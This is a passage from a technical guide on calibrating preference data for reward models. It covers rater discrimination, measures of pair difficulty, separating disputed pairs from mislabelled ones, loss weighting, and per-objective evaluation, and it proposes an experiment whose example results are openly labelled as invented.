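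**One discrimination parameter per group is usually enough to start with.** Shejole and colleagues estimated the reliability of each of 4,091 workers who had compared the ages of faces. Accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 79.2%, though the worst workers had already been removed from the data. The method helped much more when they added artificial spammers, and less when each worker had made few comparisons. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that adding discrimination parameters did not improve a Rasch model of language models' test results, probably because there were too few test takers.

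Developers who do want a parameter for each rater can pull uncertain estimates towards the average. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a slope and an offset for each rater to convert reward scores into ratings from 0 to 100. On PRISM, this reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which cancel when the same rater compares two answers, so preference pairs would probably benefit less. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) also limits how far each rater's parameters can move, so that the model can't use extreme values to fit contradictory labels.

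*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that separates quality from noise by predicting a mean score and a spread for each answer. Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of either, so the method adds two coarse labels, which record whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. With thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer that exceeds the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the rates are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2.

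A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with coarse labels from an AI judge scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model. It scored slightly lower than the Bradley-Terry model on another benchmark, PPE-P (58.2% against 59.3%). Some of the gain on RewardBench may reflect information from the judge's labels rather than better separation of quality and noise.

**No model of this kind can correct for attention that varies from pair to pair.** *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that uniform inattention only rescales the rewards, while uneven attention can reverse the fitted ranking. A developer can test for uneven attention with three answers, X, Y and Z. If the log-odds are 1 for X over Y and 1 for Y over Z, they should be 2 for X over Z. If raters skim the last pair and its log-odds shrink to 1, no set of scores fits all three comparisons.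 This test doesn't detect habits such as favouring concise answers, so the developer has to look for those separately.

### Step 4: Measure difficulty in more than one way

For each objective, the developer records four measures. The example might give:

| Average over pairs | Harmlessness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who choose the better answer | 93% | 69% |
| Rating gap on a ten-point scale | 5.2 | 2.8 |
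| Representation distance | 4 | 1 |
| Validation loss | 0.24 | 0.67 |

In this example, most of the large difference between the validation losses comes from closer and less consistent comparisons. Subtracting the loss that no model could remove (0.21 and 0.60) leaves only 0.03 and 0.07 to learn. The small representation distance is still a sign that the model may learn correctness slowly.

If the rating gap comes from an AI judge, the judge needs checking too. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested whether seven judges measured consistently when the wording of their instructions changed. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) models the quality of a summary separately from the strictness of the rater and from how hard it is to score well on each dimension. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the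 same kind of model to ratings of hate speech. Strictness lowers both answers' ratings, so it largely cancels out of the rating gap, except when both answers are at the bottom of the scale.

Difficulty also depends on the model, which limits how long these measurements stay valid. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six test sets from the results of more than 4,000 language models per set. Newer Qwen3 models, which hadn't contributed to the estimates, also did worse on the questions rated harder, so much of a question's difficulty is shared across models. But the estimates bore little relation to human measures such as school grade or expert ratings. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) found that rankings of prompts by difficulty only partly carry over between models. A developer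 can therefore start with measurements from a related model but shouldn't substitute human agreement for them.

### Step 5: Separate subtle pairs from disputed and mislabelled ones

A split vote can happen by chance, so it doesn't show that people disagree about values. If five raters each have a 65% chance of picking the better answer, they will split three to two on 52% of pairs. In the example, about 112 of the 250 sampled correctness pairs would split this way.

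The developer can send these pairs to experts who have more time and must explain their choices, and ask the original raters the same questions again a few weeks later.

| Result | Likely explanation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree with the recorded label | Subtle difference | Keep the pair |
| Experts agree on the other answer | Wrong label | Correct the label |
| Raters repeat their opposing choices | Settled disagreement | Keep the votes separate by group |
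| Raters change their own choices | No stable preference, or a difference they can't see | Use a target near 50% |

Suppose the experts agree on 97 of the 112 pairs and disagree on the other 15 about how much detail a correct answer needs. Then about 6% of the correctness dataset is disputed, far less than the votes suggested.

Correcting labels changes the raters' discrimination, so the developer has to estimate it again. If experts with a discrimination of 1 relabel the correctness pairs but the model still assumes 0.5, it will assign a grade of correctness a value of 2.4 instead of 1.2, because it will correct for careless votes that the relabeling already corrected.

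Settled disagreements are different. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if one means the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A single reward for the better answer would suppress one of these answers.

In one study, three Malaysian participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority support. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of answers overall, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some of the rejected alternatives reflect coherent local views.

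When two groups hold different views, calibration should not average those views away. The developer can put both groups' votes on one scale while recording which group cast each vote, and then train a separate reward for each group or state the group in the prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences taught reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format, and that writing down which preference each pair expresses helped prevent this.

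### Step 6: Match the difficulty or correct with weights

For the correctness raters, the developer puts the discrimination inside the loss, which becomes $-\log \sigma(0.5\,d)$ for a reward gap $d$. The best-fitting gap per grade then rises from 0.6 to 1.2. But the gradient is

$$0.5\,\big(1-\sigma(0.5\,d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta d$$

so at the start of training it is only half as long as before. The correction gives the model the right target but slows its progress towards it. Multiplying the loss on these pairs by 2 restores the original speed at the start without changing the target.

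The mixture of easy and hard pairs still differs between the objectives. The developer can even it out by giving each pair a weight of 0.625 in the two groups of 4,000 and 2.5 in the two groups of 1,000. Each group then has the total weight of 2,500 pairs, and the developer keeps every pair, whereas a selection threshold would remove some. The developer can sort pairs outside the sample into groups using validation loss or an AI judge's ratings, after checking the chosen measure against the sample.

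There are good reasons to keep both easy and hard pairs. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on one of ten difficulty levels at a time and found that the models improved most at neighbouring levels and less at distant ones. Some did worse on distant levels than they had before training. The study used questions with correct answers, not preference pairs, but a model that learns harmlessness only from obvious cases could have the same problem.

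In the example, matching reduces the weight on the hard correctness pairs, which the model may need most. An alternative is to keep the original proportions and adjust the weights by excess loss during training, as AutoMixAlign does.

A developer can also learn the weights directly. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick et al., 2026) trains a reward model on a large, noisy dataset and measures its loss on a small, trusted target set. It then calculates how a small change in each training pair's weight would have changed that loss, adjusts the weights and repeats. The loss of a half-billion-parameter reward model on held-out science, mathematics and coding pairs fell from 0.663, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, to 0.557.

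They also trained a simple rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text. The rule worked on new pairs, and weights learned with the small model improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. Since the method accepts any differentiable target, a developer could use the intended outcomes on cross-objective pairs as the target, though nobody seems to have tried this. The target would have to cover every objective, because nothing in the method protects a value that the target leaves out.

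### Step 7: Test each objective separately, and test again later

An average over all held-out pairs can hide a poorly learned objective. The developer should instead report results for each objective at each level of difficulty, and for new pairs in which the objectives conflict. In the example, the target is the probability implied by a reward of 1.2 per grade.

| Held-out pairs | Target | Model after one epoch |
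|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, three grades | 97% | 96% |
| Harmlessness, one grade | 77% | 74% |
| Correctness, three grades | 97% | 93% |
| Correctness, one grade | 77% | 61% |
| Conflict of one grade each, harmless answer preferred | 50% | 65% |

The model favours the harmless answer in conflicts, as an uncorrected model would, but here the cause is that it has not yet learned the subtle correctness pairs. The labels are already on one scale, so the right response is to train more or give those pairs more weight. Changing the exchange rate would hide the problem.

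A new model, or the same model after more training, needs new measurements of representation distance and validation loss. Human votes don't need to be collected again unless the raters, the instructions or the kinds of answers have changed.

### The nearest existing application

A September 2026 method by Yazdani and colleagues comes closest to using psychometric calibration in training. It uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging the answers to a prompt. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the share of available points the answer earns. Yazdani and colleagues instead use the met criteria to estimate the answer's overall quality, and that estimate is the reward.

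The method uses the two-parameter model with the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$ in place of the logistic one, so an answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability $\Phi(a_j(z-b_j))$. A small network predicts the difficulty $b_j$ and the discrimination $a_j$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so the method also works for new rubrics. The reward is the most probable $z$ given the judge's verdicts and a normal prior centred on zero. After each training step, the network adjusts its predictions to fit the latest verdicts.

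Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. An answer that meets only the hardest criterion gets a reward of −0.25, while one that meets only the easiest gets −0.34. The order reverses for answers that meet two criteria, where one that fails the hardest gets 0.34 and one that fails the easiest gets 0.25. Simply counting the criteria met would give both answers in each comparison the same score.

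The table shows the average percentage of criteria that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model met across four datasets.

| Training | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| GRPO with rubric points | 73.4 |
| Quality estimate, network fixed | 74.6 |
| Quality estimate, network updated during training | 75.1 |

The gain was larger on criteria that the starting model often failed. On medical and science prompts, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight difficulty bands, including all the harder ones. But with a smaller Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method was within 0.2 points of ordinary GRPO. Each result comes from a single training run, so the gain may not be reliable. The network's predictions of difficulty from text correlated only moderately with actual difficulty (0.38 to 0.48).

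The method's main limitation for training several values is that it assumes all criteria reflect one shared quality. Rubric points express how much a criterion *should* count, but the method replaces them with weights based on how much a verdict reveals about that quality. A safety criterion that has little to do with the other criteria would get a low discrimination and hardly affect the reward, however important it is. A developer could avoid this by estimating quality separately for each objective and combining the estimates at the intended exchange rate. Yazdani and colleagues suggest several quality targets for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

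*ZPD Detector* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to select fine-tuning data. It estimates a model's ability with the Rasch formula and picks the examples the model has closest to a 50% chance of getting right. A Llama model trained on 10% of a set of medical exam questions, chosen this way, reached 57.7% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for a random 10% and 58.1% for the full set. The method is closer to selection by loss than to psychometric calibration, because it estimates difficulty from a single model's loss rather than from many test takers. It also deals with correct answers rather than preferences.

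### An experiment that varies only difficulty

The central claim is that obvious pairs give their value too much influence in a mixture. Testing it requires two values, such as privacy and correctness, each with an easy and a hard version whose flaws are equally serious. In every privacy pair, the rejected answer reveals someone's home address, and in every correctness pair, it gives a wrong number. The easy version puts the flaw in the first sentence, and the hard version puts the same flaw in the middle of a long answer.

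Developers would train reward models on all four combinations, using 10,000 pairs per value, the same prompts, and labels that are correct by construction. They would then test each model on new conflicts, in which one answer protects the address but has the wrong number and the other has the right number but reveals the address. Both flaws should be obvious in half of these conflicts and hard to spot in the other half, so that neither training version has an advantage.

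The table gives invented results for two possible outcomes, as the percentage of conflicts in which the model prefers the private answer.

| Privacy pairs | Correctness pairs | If difficulty has no effect | If obvious pairs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 60% | 60% |
| Easy | Hard | 60% | 77% |
| Hard | Easy | 60% | 40% |
| Hard | Hard | 60% | 60% |

The preference does not have to be 50%, because a model may favor one value from the start. The important figure is the difference between the two middle rows.

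Even a large difference would have two possible explanations. The model may learn less from hard pairs whatever they are mixed with, or the easy dataset may reduce what it learns from the hard one. To tell these apart, the researchers would measure accuracy on held-out hard correctness pairs after training with easy privacy pairs, with hard privacy pairs and with no privacy pairs. If accuracy is the same in all three cases, the easy pairs aren't reducing what the model learns from the hard ones.

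This takes 40 runs for each model size and training method, with five random seeds per condition and models also trained on each of the four datasets alone. Testing at several points during training would show whether the difference disappears with more training, and repeating the experiment with DPO would show whether it depends on a reward model. The same design can test calibration. If the corrections in step 6 work, the results in the two middle rows should move towards those in the other two without lowering accuracy on either value.
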